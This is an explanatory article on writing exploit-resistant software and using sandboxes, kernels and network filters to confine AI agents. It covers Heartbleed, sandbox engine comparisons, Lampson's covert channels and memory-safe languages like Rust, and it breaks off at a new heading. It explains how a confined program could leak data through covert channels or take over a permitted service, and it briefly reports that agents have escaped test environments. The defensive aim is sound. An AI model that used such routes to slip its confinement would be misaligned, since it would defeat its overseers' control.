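# Writing software that resists exploitation, and relying on it to constrain AI

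## What an exploit is and where software stands between an AI and the world

Software security is the part of computer engineering that deals with making programs follow their owners' rules even when someone tries to make them do otherwise. It developed around armies, banks and the internet. Now that AI systems run commands, write programs and operate equipment, it also helps constrain them, because much of what blocks their access to things they aren't allowed to use is ordinary software, with the same kinds of errors as any other.

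### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or hardware that lets someone make it do something its owner did not permit. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to do this. A flaw can exist for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and many bugs are not vulnerabilities because nobody gains anything by triggering them.

What counts as forbidden depends on the owner. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of reported flaws, defines a vulnerability in its glossary entry *Vulnerability* as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An owner who never settled on a policy will have trouble saying whether a given behaviour is a flaw. The entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, is broader and also covers weak procedures and internal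 controls, so a careless routine for handing out passwords would count.

Privilege is the set of things a program or user may do on a machine. Ordinary applications have little of it, and the processor blocks them from executing certain instructions, while the core of the operating system has nearly all of it. Many attacks therefore use one flaw to run the attacker's instructions inside a low-privilege program, then a second flaw to raise that privilege.

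A patch is a software change that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch because the maker does not yet know of it. According to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*, the term first described software that hackers had copied from a developer's machine before its release, and later referred to the time a maker has had to repair a flaw. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an n-day.

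Public flaws get a number in a catalogue called CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Many software makers assign the numbers for their own products, under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Entries are short. *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), on the site of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, is the entry for Heartbleed, the flaw described next. It names the type of error and the affected versions, and rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10, or "high". An older version of the scoring formula gives the same flaw 5.0, or "medium", which is a good reason not to read much into such scores.

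### Heartbleed, step by step

Heartbleed, a flaw made public on 7 April 2014, was in OpenSSL, a free code library that many web servers used to encrypt their traffic. The encryption follows a protocol called TLS, which is used for web addresses that begin with "https". *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) specified a small addition to the protocol that lets either end of a quiet connection send a "heartbeat" message to check that the other end is still there. The message consists of one byte for its type, two bytes that state the length of the payload, the payload itself, which can be any content, and at least sixteen bytes of random padding. The receiver must send back an exact copy of the payload.

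The sender fills in the two length bytes, and vulnerable servers did not check them against the payload's actual size. Suppose a message carries a one-byte payload, but its length field is set to 65,535, the largest number two bytes can hold. A vulnerable server would copy 65,535 bytes into the reply, starting from the payload's location in its memory. The first byte would be the payload, and the rest would be whatever the server held in the adjoining memory, which might include another visitor's password or the private key the server used to prove its identity.

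The standard had provided for this case. It tells the receiver to discard silently any message whose stated length is too large, and OpenSSL's code lacked the check. The patch added it. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* gives the condition that a message has to meet before the server answers:

1 + 2 + stated payload length + 16 ≤ length of the record received

In the example, the left side comes to 65,554, but the record received is only 20 bytes long, so a patched server drops the message. NIST describes the failure as a chain in which the missing check lets a false number through, that number sets the wrong size for the copy, the copy runs past the end of the data, and the server leaks secrets. Only the missing check is a mistake in the code, and adding it prevents the later steps.

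OpenSSL's advisory, *SECADV 20140407* (2014), says the flaw exposed up to 64 kilobytes of memory. That limit applied to a single heartbeat, and an attacker could send any number of them. *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), a post on a cryptography blog, contrasts the flaw, which required no interesting cryptography to exploit, with the elaborate attacks on TLS of the preceding years. Engineers at Codenomicon, a security firm and one of the flaw's two discoverers, attacked their own servers and reported the result in *The Heartbleed Bug*. Without a password or inside knowledge, they took their own private keys, user names, passwords, emails and business documents, and the attack left nothing abnormal in the logs.

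*The Matter of Heartbleed*, a study by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues later that year, estimated that between 24 and 55% of the HTTPS servers among the million most popular sites had been vulnerable. The range is wide because the team began scanning two days after the announcement, when many sites had already installed the patch, and had to infer how many had been vulnerable before then. The upper figure counts every site that supported heartbeats and ran an affected make of web server. The lower figure counts only sites on affected servers that had also supported newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL introduced in the same release as the heartbeat.

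OpenSSL had shipped the faulty code since March 2012, and nobody reported it for two years. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Codenomicon found it independently about two weeks later. In traffic recorded at four sites, Durumeric and colleagues saw no zero-day attacks, meaning none from before the announcement, though four sites are too few to rule out a careful attacker elsewhere. The announcement let defenders repair their servers, but it also showed attackers where to look. Attempts began less than 24 hours later and eventually came from almost 700 sources. Canada's tax agency lost the social insurance numbers of about 900 people over six hours that week, according to the AFP report *Canadians' tax data stolen in Heartbleed breach* (2014).

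All of the hundred most popular sites had installed the patch within 48 hours, but almost two months later, 3% of the HTTPS sites in the top million still had not. Installing the patch also did not make a stolen key safe to use again. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates, which tie a key to a site, within the following month. Of those, 14% kept the old private key, which made the replacement useless.

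### Memory errors, logic errors and wrong settings

Heartbleed is a memory error that let the program read outside the block of memory it was allowed to use. Errors that let a program write outside such a block are often worse, since they can let an attacker take over the program.

A logic error is a mistake in what the author told the code to do, and it involves no stray memory access. One such error, disclosed in 2008, made the OpenSSL package in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, generate keys from so little randomness that only a few hundred thousand were possible, few enough for an attacker to list them all.

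A wrong setting can make software exploitable even if its code is faultless. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* gives the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company, where in 2017 anyone on the internet could open a sensitive application by typing "admin" as both user name and password.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A programming language that prevents out-of-bounds memory access would have prevented Heartbleed, but not the Debian or Equifax failures. The distinction also affects what a buyer can learn from the public CVE catalogue. Under the CVE rules, an insecure default setting should normally count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes later should not. A product with no listed vulnerabilities can therefore still be open to attack in a particular installation.

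### The layers of a computer

The lowest layer of a computer is the hardware, meaning the processor, the memory chips and the attached devices. The next layer is firmware, the software built into a device that starts it and runs beneath its operating system. Many servers then have a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into separate virtual machines so that several customers can share it. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, whose core, the kernel, controls which memory, files and network connections each program may use. Applications, such as a web server, a database, or the program through which an AI issues its commands, run on top of the operating system.

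Each layer enforces limits on the layers above it, using mechanisms that the layer below supplies. The kernel, for example, keeps two applications apart by setting up tables that the processor uses to check which memory each may access. If the processor doesn't apply these tables properly, the separation fails even if the kernel's code is perfect. Something close to this happened with Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that Van Oorschot discusses in the *Epilogue* to his textbook *Computer Security and the Internet*. Modern processors save time by executing instructions early, on a guess that they will be needed, and the traces this leaves in the processor's cache exposed kernel data.

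The same applies to software higher up, such as a firewall, which filters network traffic. Anderson's *Network Attack and Defense*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that if the operating system under a firewall has a vulnerability, an attacker may take over the firewall. Its filtering rules then offer no protection, however well they are written.

Damage spreads less easily from upper layers to lower ones. If the lower layers are sound, they can contain a flaw in a program above them, but they can't protect secrets that the program itself can read. Heartbleed exposed the server program's memory but not the rest of the machine, because the kernel still kept programs apart. However, that memory often held the site's private key, and the lower layers weren't designed to stop a program from reading its own data.

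### Why the attacker has the easier task

A defender must close every usable path into a system, because an attacker needs only one. In cryptography, the defender can add a margin of safety with little effort, since each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key. Ordinary software gives the defender no comparable way to multiply the attacker's work.

The usual methods for dealing with accidents also don't carry over well. Boehme and Moore, in a working draft on information security, argue that game theory suits the subject better than probability theory because malice is strategic. Heartbleed, for example, was triggered by a message that misstated its own length. Normal programs state the length correctly, so years of ordinary traffic could pass without any sign of the flaw, while an attacker who chose the input could trigger it every time. A failure rate measured on ordinary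 use is therefore a poor guide to the risk from such a flaw.

Van Oorschot applies this to testing. An ordinary test checks whether a program departs from its specification. A security test must also check whether the designer's assumptions about the attacker are true, and a complete one would require predicting everything an attacker might do, which he says appears impossible.

The asymmetry has limits, though. A flaw is of no use to an attacker if the program containing it can reach nothing of value, and an attacker facing several independent barriers must find a way through each. The Center for AI Safety's essay goes further and argues that a system built and run by an ideal defender would have no vulnerabilities, so even an ideal attacker could not get in. The essay qualifies this in a footnote, noting that the specification may be wrong, that someone may trick an authorised user, and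 that a side channel (a leak of information through timing, power use or another physical effect of computing) can fall outside a mathematical proof. Removing whole classes of flaw at once does seem achievable, and Van Oorschot also recommends starting there.

### The two roles of software

Software stands between an AI and the world in two places. In the first, it confines the AI. A developer who lets an AI agent (a model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results) run programs will usually put it in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to the rest of the machine and the network. The sandbox, the kernel or hypervisor beneath it and the network filters together form the software boundary, meaning the software people rely on to stop an AI from reaching or changing what it is not allowed to. The AI, as the possible adversary, starts inside with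 permission to run code, which an outside attacker would normally have to gain first. But the developer chooses the whole environment and can switch it off.

In its second role, software operates infrastructure such as power grids, water treatment plants, ports and data centres. A human or AI attacker may try to seize these systems from outside. An AI that the operator has put in charge of them can do damage without an exploit, because it already has the privileges to open valves and trip breakers. Even a perfect software boundary would not prevent this. These facilities also tend to run old equipment that is hard to shut down for repairs.

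The Center for AI Safety's essay, from about early 2024, claims that serious infrastructure attacks are rare more because potential attackers hold back than because the systems are well built. It cites the ransomware attack that shut a major US oil pipeline for several days in 2021, and the Chinese operation that US agencies call Volt Typhoon, which planted access in American infrastructure networks for possible later use. These cases show that attackers can get in, but not how much harm an attacker without a state's resources could do, which the essay doesn't measure.

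The two roles share much of their code. Durumeric and colleagues found Heartbleed, a bug caused by a single missing check in one library, in 74 sets of devices and software packages. These included management modules for IBM servers and a product that gives remote access to industrial controllers, so the same bug affected both computing hardware and the equipment that runs plants.

Unlike a human attacker, an AI can work as many copies at once, none of which gets tired or bored. Those copies can read more code than any team of people could, so developers can no longer assume that a flaw will stay hidden just because few people have looked for it.

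Anyone building or judging software for either role starts by deciding what the software must guarantee and how much code has to be correct for the guarantee to hold. The builder then writes that code with fewer exploitable errors and proves a small core of it correct. Most of any system comes from other people, so the builder must also check borrowed code and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways around a system's protections that someone put there on purpose. The firmware and processors underneath need securing too. Some flaws will survive all this, and AI tools are finding them in growing numbers, so defenders have to find them before attackers do and then get the fixes into machines already in use. In a power station or waterworks, physical limits must hold even if the software fails. The last task is to test whether the whole system would contain an AI, which is already a practical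 question because agents have escaped the environments built to test them.

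## Deciding what must hold and counting the code it rests on

The first step in building a software boundary is to write a threat model, which lists what must never happen, who might cause it and with what powers, and every channel through which the confined program may send or receive anything. For an AI agent that writes code, the threat model might specify that the agent must not read passwords outside its project, send data anywhere except the company's code store, or alter the log of its own commands.

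A security requirement needs to specify what an attacker can do as carefully as what the attacker must not be able to do. *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, a page from the makers of the widely used sandbox gVisor, grades attackers by what they control. An attacker who controls the disk image from which a sandbox starts can add a program to the image that runs with full privileges inside the sandbox. One who controls the sandbox's configuration can choose both the image and which host directories appear inside the sandbox, and so may not need to exploit a flaw at all. It is prudent to assume that an AI that runs its own code has full privileges inside the sandbox and knows how the sandbox works.

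A threat model also determines which evidence is relevant. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products, assuming that one operator runs hostile code on its own machines. They left out side channels, attacks between customers who share a machine, and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes. A cloud company with rival customers on one machine would need other tests.

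### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could let someone else's program work on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Wrong results are evidence that the program did its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no trace. With an AI agent, the developer takes the customer's place, and the agent could leak data to anyone outside. The developer must also stop the agent from changing things outside, which Lampson's note doesn't cover.

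Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file or sending a message. Others use features not meant for communication. Suppose the system stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A confined program with permission only to read can open the file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. A cooperating program outside tries to open the same file for writing and gets the bit from whether the attempt fails. Lampson used two more files as clocks to signal when each program was ready.

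He sorted the channels into three groups. Storage channels use anything that the confined program can change and an outsider can read, including the state of that file. Legitimate channels are meant to carry information out. The bill for the service is one, and a program could encode a few extra bits in it. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. Course notes from UNC give a simple example. The program computes hard for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps to send a 0, while its partner watches the load on the machine. Later writers drew the lines differently, and a technical bulletin on Multics, an early shared operating system, treats some storage channels as covert too.

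Total isolation would block all of these, but Lampson called it "quite impractical", because even reading a file requires a call to the operating system. He proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined too. For the legitimate and covert channels he added masking, where the caller decides in advance what goes into them. For example, an AI limited to picking one of four options for each of 100 questions can send at most 200 bits through its answers, while free text can carry far more.

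Masking a covert channel is inefficient, since the system may have to slow the program down or generate false activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of performance, but that closing covert ones seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson also suggested a less demanding option, which is to limit how fast a covert channel can run. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes, while a terabyte of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) would take about 250,000 years.

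### Refusal by default, least privilege and small mechanisms

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces the passage for a security course. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as lessons from experience, because there was no known method for building a large general-purpose system without flaws. Three of the principles matter most for confinement.

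Refusal by default means that a program gets only the access someone has explicitly granted. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a program that lacks a permission it needs stops working and someone complains. When a designer instead lists what is prohibited and forgets something, everything works normally and the vulnerability remains.

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires. This limits the damage from an error or a takeover, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

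The principle they called economy of mechanism is to keep the protective code small and simple. Errors like Heartbleed's don't show up in ordinary use, so people have to look for them by reading the code line by line, which they can only do thoroughly if there isn't much of it.

### Comparing the trusted code

Trusted code is all the code whose failure would break a given protection. Its size depends mainly on the method of isolation.

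- A container is a group of ordinary processes that share the host's kernel but see only their own files and processes. A program such as runc sets it up.
- A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is an ordinary program that stands between the sandboxed code and the host. It answers most system calls (requests that programs make to the kernel) itself and makes a limited set of calls to the host.
- A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own guest kernel. A monitor program on the host, such as Firecracker, supplies it with a few simulated devices.
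- A separation kernel does little except divide the machine into partitions and control which of them may communicate. The smallest have around 10,000 lines, few enough for formal verification.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested the first three kinds with each product's default settings. They counted the system calls each engine's filter lets it make to the host. They also checked which of 14 risky kernel features sandboxed code could reach. Each feature is linked to a known family of attacks.

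| Method and engine | Engine's own lines | System calls allowed | Risky features reachable | Flaws published in 24 months (escapes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container: runc | 310,000 | no filter | 11 of 14 | 4 (4) |
| User-space kernel: gVisor | not given | 84 | 5 of 14 | 3 (0) |
| MicroVM: Firecracker | 85,000 | 55 | 7 of 14 | 2 (2) |
| MicroVM: Cloud Hypervisor | not given | filtered, number unknown | 12 of 14 | 2 (1) |
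| MicroVM: libkrun | 72,000 | no filter | 11 of 14 | 0 |
| Separation kernel | about 10,000 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

An escape here means a flaw that could let code cross from the sandbox to the host, even if no one has shown a complete attack.

The line counts leave out the Linux kernel, which all five engines run on. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four counting tools on a June 2026 test version and found 43.2 million lines. About 32.4 million were code, and the rest were mostly comments and blanks. Firecracker's 85,000 lines restrict how a sandboxed program can reach the kernel, but they don't replace it.

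The same score can also mean different things. Runc and libkrun both leave 11 risky features reachable. In runc's container, these features are in the host's kernel. In libkrun's microVM, system calls go first to the guest kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel must still escape the virtual machine. The container result is also worse than many other containers would get, because Daytona, the product tested, turns off Docker's standard filter, which blocks system calls by default but allows 361 unconditionally.

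The five engines had 11 published flaws between them in the two years to May 2026, against about 3,500 for the Linux kernel. The gap is hard to interpret because the kernel's maintainers give CVE numbers to a very wide range of fixes, and a higher count can result from more searching. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not rank libkrun by its count of zero, because they found no public testing programme or outside study that would have exposed flaws.

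Firecracker's filter allows the fewest system calls, yet both of its published flaws were escapes, one in a simulated device and the other in the helper program that sets up its restrictions. The filter limits what an attacker can do to the host's kernel after taking over Firecracker, but it does nothing about errors in Firecracker itself.

For code that may be hostile, these results favour a user-space kernel or a well-configured microVM over a container. They don't show which of the two is better, and the paper includes no overall ranking.

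### How many flaws to expect

A simple calculation shows why size matters. Assume one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines of code:

expected flaws = lines of code ÷ 10,000

A kernel of 30 million lines would then have 3,000 flaws on average, Firecracker's own code would have eight or nine, and a kernel of 10,000 lines would have one. A team that found and fixed 99% of the flaws in the large kernel would still leave 30, but in the small kernel, fixing one flaw might remove them all. If flaws occur independently, the small kernel has about a 37% chance of having no flaws to begin with, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for Firecracker.

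The calculation treats all the code as equally exposed, but exposure varies. Leemhuis points out in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of Linux consists of drivers. The largest, for AMD graphics chips, has about 6.35 million lines, which would mean about 635 flaws at the assumed density. But it normally loads only on machines with a matching chip, so those flaws are no use to an attacker on other servers.

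The count should include only the code that the confined program can cause to run. If a filter left only 5% of the 30 million lines within reach, the expected number of usable flaws would fall from 3,000 to 150, even if none were fixed. For example, two memory errors were found in vsock, the kernel's code for communication between virtual machines and their hosts. Andronchik and Lokhmakov judge that these errors exposed containers directly, microVMs only through their guest kernels, and gVisor hardly at all, because it doesn't pass that type of connection on. Counting system calls is a rough way to measure reach, though, since one call may run a few lines and another may give access to a whole driver.

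The assumed density is even less certain. The kernel's 3,500 published flaws come to about 1.1 per 10,000 lines of code, but this is weak support for the assumption. The count covers only flaws that people found over two years, many of them are no use from inside a sandbox, and nobody knows how many remain. The same calculation gives 0.13 for runc and 0.24 for Firecracker, but with four flaws in one and two in the other, the difference could easily be chance. Density also varies with the programming language, the age of the code and how hard people have tested it. The calculation is useful for comparing designs whose sizes differ a thousandfold, but not for predicting how many flaws a product has.

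A small program can still be badly structured. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four programs that run AI agents on users' own machines, including one whose makers deliberately keep its code short. In all four, the part that enforced limits on file access had the same privileges as the part that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text handling could get around the limits.

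### Every permitted service joins the trusted code

An agent that writes software usually needs to install packages of ready-made code. Suppose its developer runs it in a sandbox that blocks the internet but allows a connection to an internal server that downloads packages on request. If that server has a flaw that lets the agent run commands on it, the agent gains the server's internet access. The sandbox is still intact, and its network filter records only permitted traffic. The trusted code therefore includes at least the parts of the server, its operating system and its libraries that the agent's requests can reach.

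Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a developer who can't trust the server has to confine it too. One way is to choose the packages in advance, copy them to a server with no outside connection, and give each sandbox its own copy. An agent that took over this server would gain only some public software. For every service on the list, including those that collect logs or run tests, the developer should ask what the agent could do with the service's access if it controlled the service completely.

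### The cost of isolation

Stronger isolation usually makes a sandbox less convenient. The gVisor project calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but notes that each needs memory set aside for it and must start a full Linux kernel. gVisor has a different drawback: programs that depend on system calls it doesn't support will fail. Engineers at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. In a post published by gVisor (2026), they report more than 74,000 comparisons with ordinary containers, and compatibility problems in about 1.7% of test cases, which they then resolved. The report comes from a satisfied user and appears on the project's own site, but it suggests that moving away from containers is practical for running and testing code. A separation kernel takes more work to adopt, because ordinary applications rely on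 the services of a full operating system, which someone has to provide in one of the partitions.

Restricting the channels usually reduces an AI's usefulness more than changing the engine does. An AI cut off from everything is of little use, since even its answer has to leave the sandbox somehow. Many coding tasks need only files, packages and a way to return the result, so a developer can keep the list of permitted channels short. Research on the open web is much harder to confine, because nearly any site the agent can contact could receive data from it. For that work, it is safer to keep secrets out of the sandbox.

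## Writing code with fewer exploitable errors

The number of flaws in the trusted code depends on its size and on the number of flaws per line. The programming language has a large effect on the number per line, because some languages prevent memory errors. Google estimates that memory errors make up 70% of severe flaws in code written in languages that allow them, and 75% of the catalogued flaws that attackers use in zero-day exploits, according to ITPro's *Inside Google's "promising and pragmatic" approach*.

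### How memory errors arise

A program keeps its data in blocks of memory and finds each block through a pointer, which is a stored address. In C and C++, which most operating system kernels are written in, the programmer has to keep track of how long each block is and whether it is still in use. If the programmer gets this wrong, the program usually keeps running and reads or writes the wrong memory.

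Heartbleed let attackers read past the end of a block of memory. Writing past the end replaces whatever comes next, which may include the address of instructions the program will run later. An attacker who controls the extra bytes can then choose that address. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical flaw of this kind in the Android code that makes preview images. Centrum.cz's *Google opravil v Androidu přes 200 bezpečnostních děr najednou* (2026) reports that the fix added checks on the image's dimensions and on a conversion between two number types. Such conversions often cause errors, because converting −1 to a type with no negative numbers produces the largest number that type can hold.

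Another error, use after release, occurs when a program gives back a block of memory but later uses its old pointer to that block. If the system has since given the block to another part of the program, say one that stores messages from visitors, the program treats a visitor's message as the data that used to be there. If that data included the address of some instructions, the visitor can now decide what the program runs.

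*Secure by Design*, a 2024 paper from Google's security engineers, dates the first report of memory-safety errors to 1972. More than half of critical open-source projects still use a language that allows them, according to a June 2024 report from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covered by Cybersecurity Dive.

### How Rust prevents them

Java and Go prevent most memory errors with a garbage collector, a part of the running program that finds blocks of memory that are no longer in use. Garbage collection takes memory and processing time, and it is awkward in a kernel or in firmware. Rust doesn't need a garbage collector because its compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) checks the use of memory before the program runs.

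In Rust, each block of memory has one owner, and the compiler inserts the instruction that releases the block when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program may borrow the block, either many at once to read it or a single one to change it, but none may keep a reference to it after its release. The compiler rejects code that breaks these rules, so it catches any use of a block after release before the program runs.

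Lengths are often unknown until the program runs, so Rust stores them with the data and checks them at each access. An ordinary Rust server that received Heartbleed's false length would have stopped with an error when it tried to read past the end of the message, so the sender could still have crashed it. A Rust server could also still leak old messages if it kept them in one large block and read from the wrong part, because every read would stay inside the block.

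Some jobs, such as controlling a hardware device or calling a library written in C, don't fit Rust's rules. For these, a programmer can mark a section "unsafe" and use pointers that the compiler doesn't check. Most of Rust's other checks still apply there, but an error in an unsafe section can corrupt memory that the safe code relies on. The guarantee for the whole program therefore depends on its unsafe sections and on any C code it calls. Reviewers can look for such errors in the marked sections, which contain about 4% of the Rust code in Android, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

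One of those sections nearly caused Android's first memory vulnerability in Rust, a write past the end of a block of memory in an image library called CrabbyAVIF. Google caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator also puts inaccessible pages around large blocks, so the overflow would have crashed the program without giving an attacker control. The crash reports didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the diagnosis. Google has since changed the reports.

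### The Android record

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep reported in an update for 2025 that the share was below 20% for the first time.

Memory flaws can fall as a share of all flaws because other kinds become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. The count rose slightly in 2023. Google had found 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year.

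The series can't show how much of the fall is due to the new languages, because Google was also hardening its old code in these years and there is no comparison version of Android whose new code stayed in C++. Flaw density is more direct evidence. Vander Stoep counts one memory flaw, the near miss, in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, which is ten times the density assumed for all exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel calculation above.

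A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. People have also had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code, so the real ratio may be smaller, but only a huge error could explain the whole difference. Even the unsafe sections seem to have far fewer memory flaws than C code. They total about 200,000 lines, which would contain 200 such flaws at the density of C, and Google has found one.

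*AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) explains why the density of flaws matters when deciding where to spend money. Removing one flaw is real progress if a program has six, but changes nothing if it has 6,000. By Google's figures, large C programs are closer to the second case, which is a strong argument for preventing memory errors rather than hunting them one at a time.

Rust also seems to save work. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review, and developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. But developers weren't assigned a language at random, and if they tend to pick Rust for easier jobs, that would explain part of the gap.

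### Why flaws in old code decay

Android's memory flaws fell even though most of its code is still in unsafe languages. Google says this is because flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code, and the number left in a given piece of code shrinks exponentially as people find and fix them. It cites a 2022 study of open-source projects that found the same pattern. Five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, depending on whose data one uses, which corresponds to a half-life of 1.7 to 2.8 years.

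flaws left = flaws at the start × (1/2)^(age ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of two years, code that is four years old keeps a quarter of its flaws. Suppose a C program contains 400 memory flaws. Every two years its developers remove half of them, while the new C code they write in that time adds 200. The total never moves. If they write the new code in Rust and leave the old code alone, apart from fixing bugs, it falls quickly. (The example treats Rust's own memory flaws as zero.)

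| Years from now | All new code in C | Half of new code in Rust | All new code in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 250 | 100 |
| 6 | 400 | 225 | 50 |

The middle column levels off at 200, so a team that stops halfway gets half the benefit. At the start, 100 of the 400 flaws are in code more than four years old. Rewriting all of that code would remove only a quarter of the flaws, but could mean replacing most of the lines in a long-lived program.

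Google's own simulation assumes a code base that doubles every six years, an average flaw lifetime of two and a half years, and a ten-year changeover to safe languages. In the simulation, memory flaws drop sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code has grown.

The decay happens because people look for flaws and fix them, so we shouldn't expect it in software that nobody maintains. Schneier (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that industrial control software tends to be old and that much device software has no security team. The measured lifetimes also come only from flaws that someone eventually found. Even in well-maintained code, an average is a poor guide to the one flaw an attacker needs. The file behind Android's critical flaw of November 2026 has a 2017 copyright date, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking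 risk* (2026), though it's unclear when the error was introduced. If AI tools now find old flaws faster, the half-life will shorten for whoever installs the fixes.

### Rewriting, hardening and hardware limits

Google is investing in making Rust work alongside its C and C++ code, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to support this. It plans to replace only selected parts of the older code. The Chromium browser project, for example, now has Rust versions of the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and a common data format, all of which can come from untrusted sources. Chromium's "Rule of 2" says that code may combine at most two of three dangerous properties: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privilege. The rule works just as well for choosing what to rewrite first in a software boundary around an AI, where the untrusted input is whatever the AI sends.

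Hardening leaves the C code in place and makes its errors harder to exploit. A stack canary, for instance, is a secret value stored just before the address a function will return to. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the canary, which the program checks before returning. Control-flow integrity restricts jumps in the program to a list of expected destinations. Most hardening needs little more than recompiling, which makes it the easiest option for old code, but the extra checks slow the program down whenever it runs. Google complains that such measures often force a trade-off between security and other product requirements. The flaws also remain, and an attacker may find one that the checks don't cover.

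Memory tagging moves the checking into the processor. In Arm's version, each 16-byte piece of memory has a four-bit tag, and each pointer carries the tag of the block it was created for. The processor compares the two at each access and can stop the program if they differ. When a program releases a block, the allocator gives the block a new tag, so old pointers to it no longer match. There are only 16 possible tags, so a stray access to a random block has about a 1 in 16 chance of going unnoticed. An attacker who learns the tags through a side channel can evade the check more often. The tags take up about 3% of memory, and the checks slow the program somewhat. Existing C programs need few changes, but they must run on a processor that supports tagging.

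CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, gives a firmer guarantee. Each pointer includes the limits of the memory it may reach and what the program may do there. A hidden bit marks the pointer as genuine, and the processor clears this bit if a program tries to forge or alter the pointer by ordinary means. An access outside the limits always fails, so guessing doesn't help. Preventing the use of memory after its release takes extra work, since the system must find and cancel old pointers before it reuses a block. Pointers grow from 8 to 16 bytes, and developers have to recompile their programs and edit some of the code. The main obstacle is that ordinary servers don't have CHERI processors. Arm's Morello boards, shipped from 2022, were research prototypes.

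A memory-safe language is the obvious choice for a new software boundary, since there is no old code to carry over. The kernel underneath is still mostly C, so hardening remains useful there, as does tagging where the processor supports it. CHERI makes most sense for an organisation that controls its own hardware and has a large body of C it can't replace. Tagging, CHERI and Rust's length checks all tend to stop the program when they catch an error, so in a plant the designer has to make sure a sudden stop leaves the equipment in a safe state.

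### Errors that remain

None of these methods can check whether a program does the right thing, so they would not have prevented Debian's weak keys. A Rust server that checks that users have logged in, but not that the files they request are theirs, will give them other people's files even if it has no memory errors. Runc, the container engine with four published escape flaws in the earlier comparison, is written mostly in Go, a memory-safe language.

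Design errors are even harder to remove, because every line of code can be correct while the design is wrong. If a design lets an AI agent approve its own requests for more access, careful coding will make those approvals more reliable but won't prevent them. A proof can rule out some logic errors, but only if someone has written down the right rule to prove.

### Why insecure code sells

Some methods for avoiding memory errors are decades old, so the amount of unsafe code needs an economic explanation as well as a technical one. Ross Anderson gave the standard account in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Buyers can't see how secure a product is. If one vendor spends an extra $20 a copy on security and a rival only claims to, buyers have no reason to pay the first vendor $20 more, and that vendor will lose money or stop spending the $20. Anderson took this argument from the economics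 of used cars, where a seller knows about hidden faults and a buyer doesn't. Software markets also reward whoever arrives first, because people want the product that others already use, so it makes business sense to ship early and fix problems later.

The seller also bears little of the loss. Anderson's example was cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security.

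Vander Stoep's figures on review time and withdrawn changes therefore matter as much as the flaw counts, because they give developers a reason to adopt Rust even if no buyer asks about security. Buyers can also check memory safety more easily than security in general, by asking which languages a product uses and how much of its code is unsafe.

### How much code AI writes

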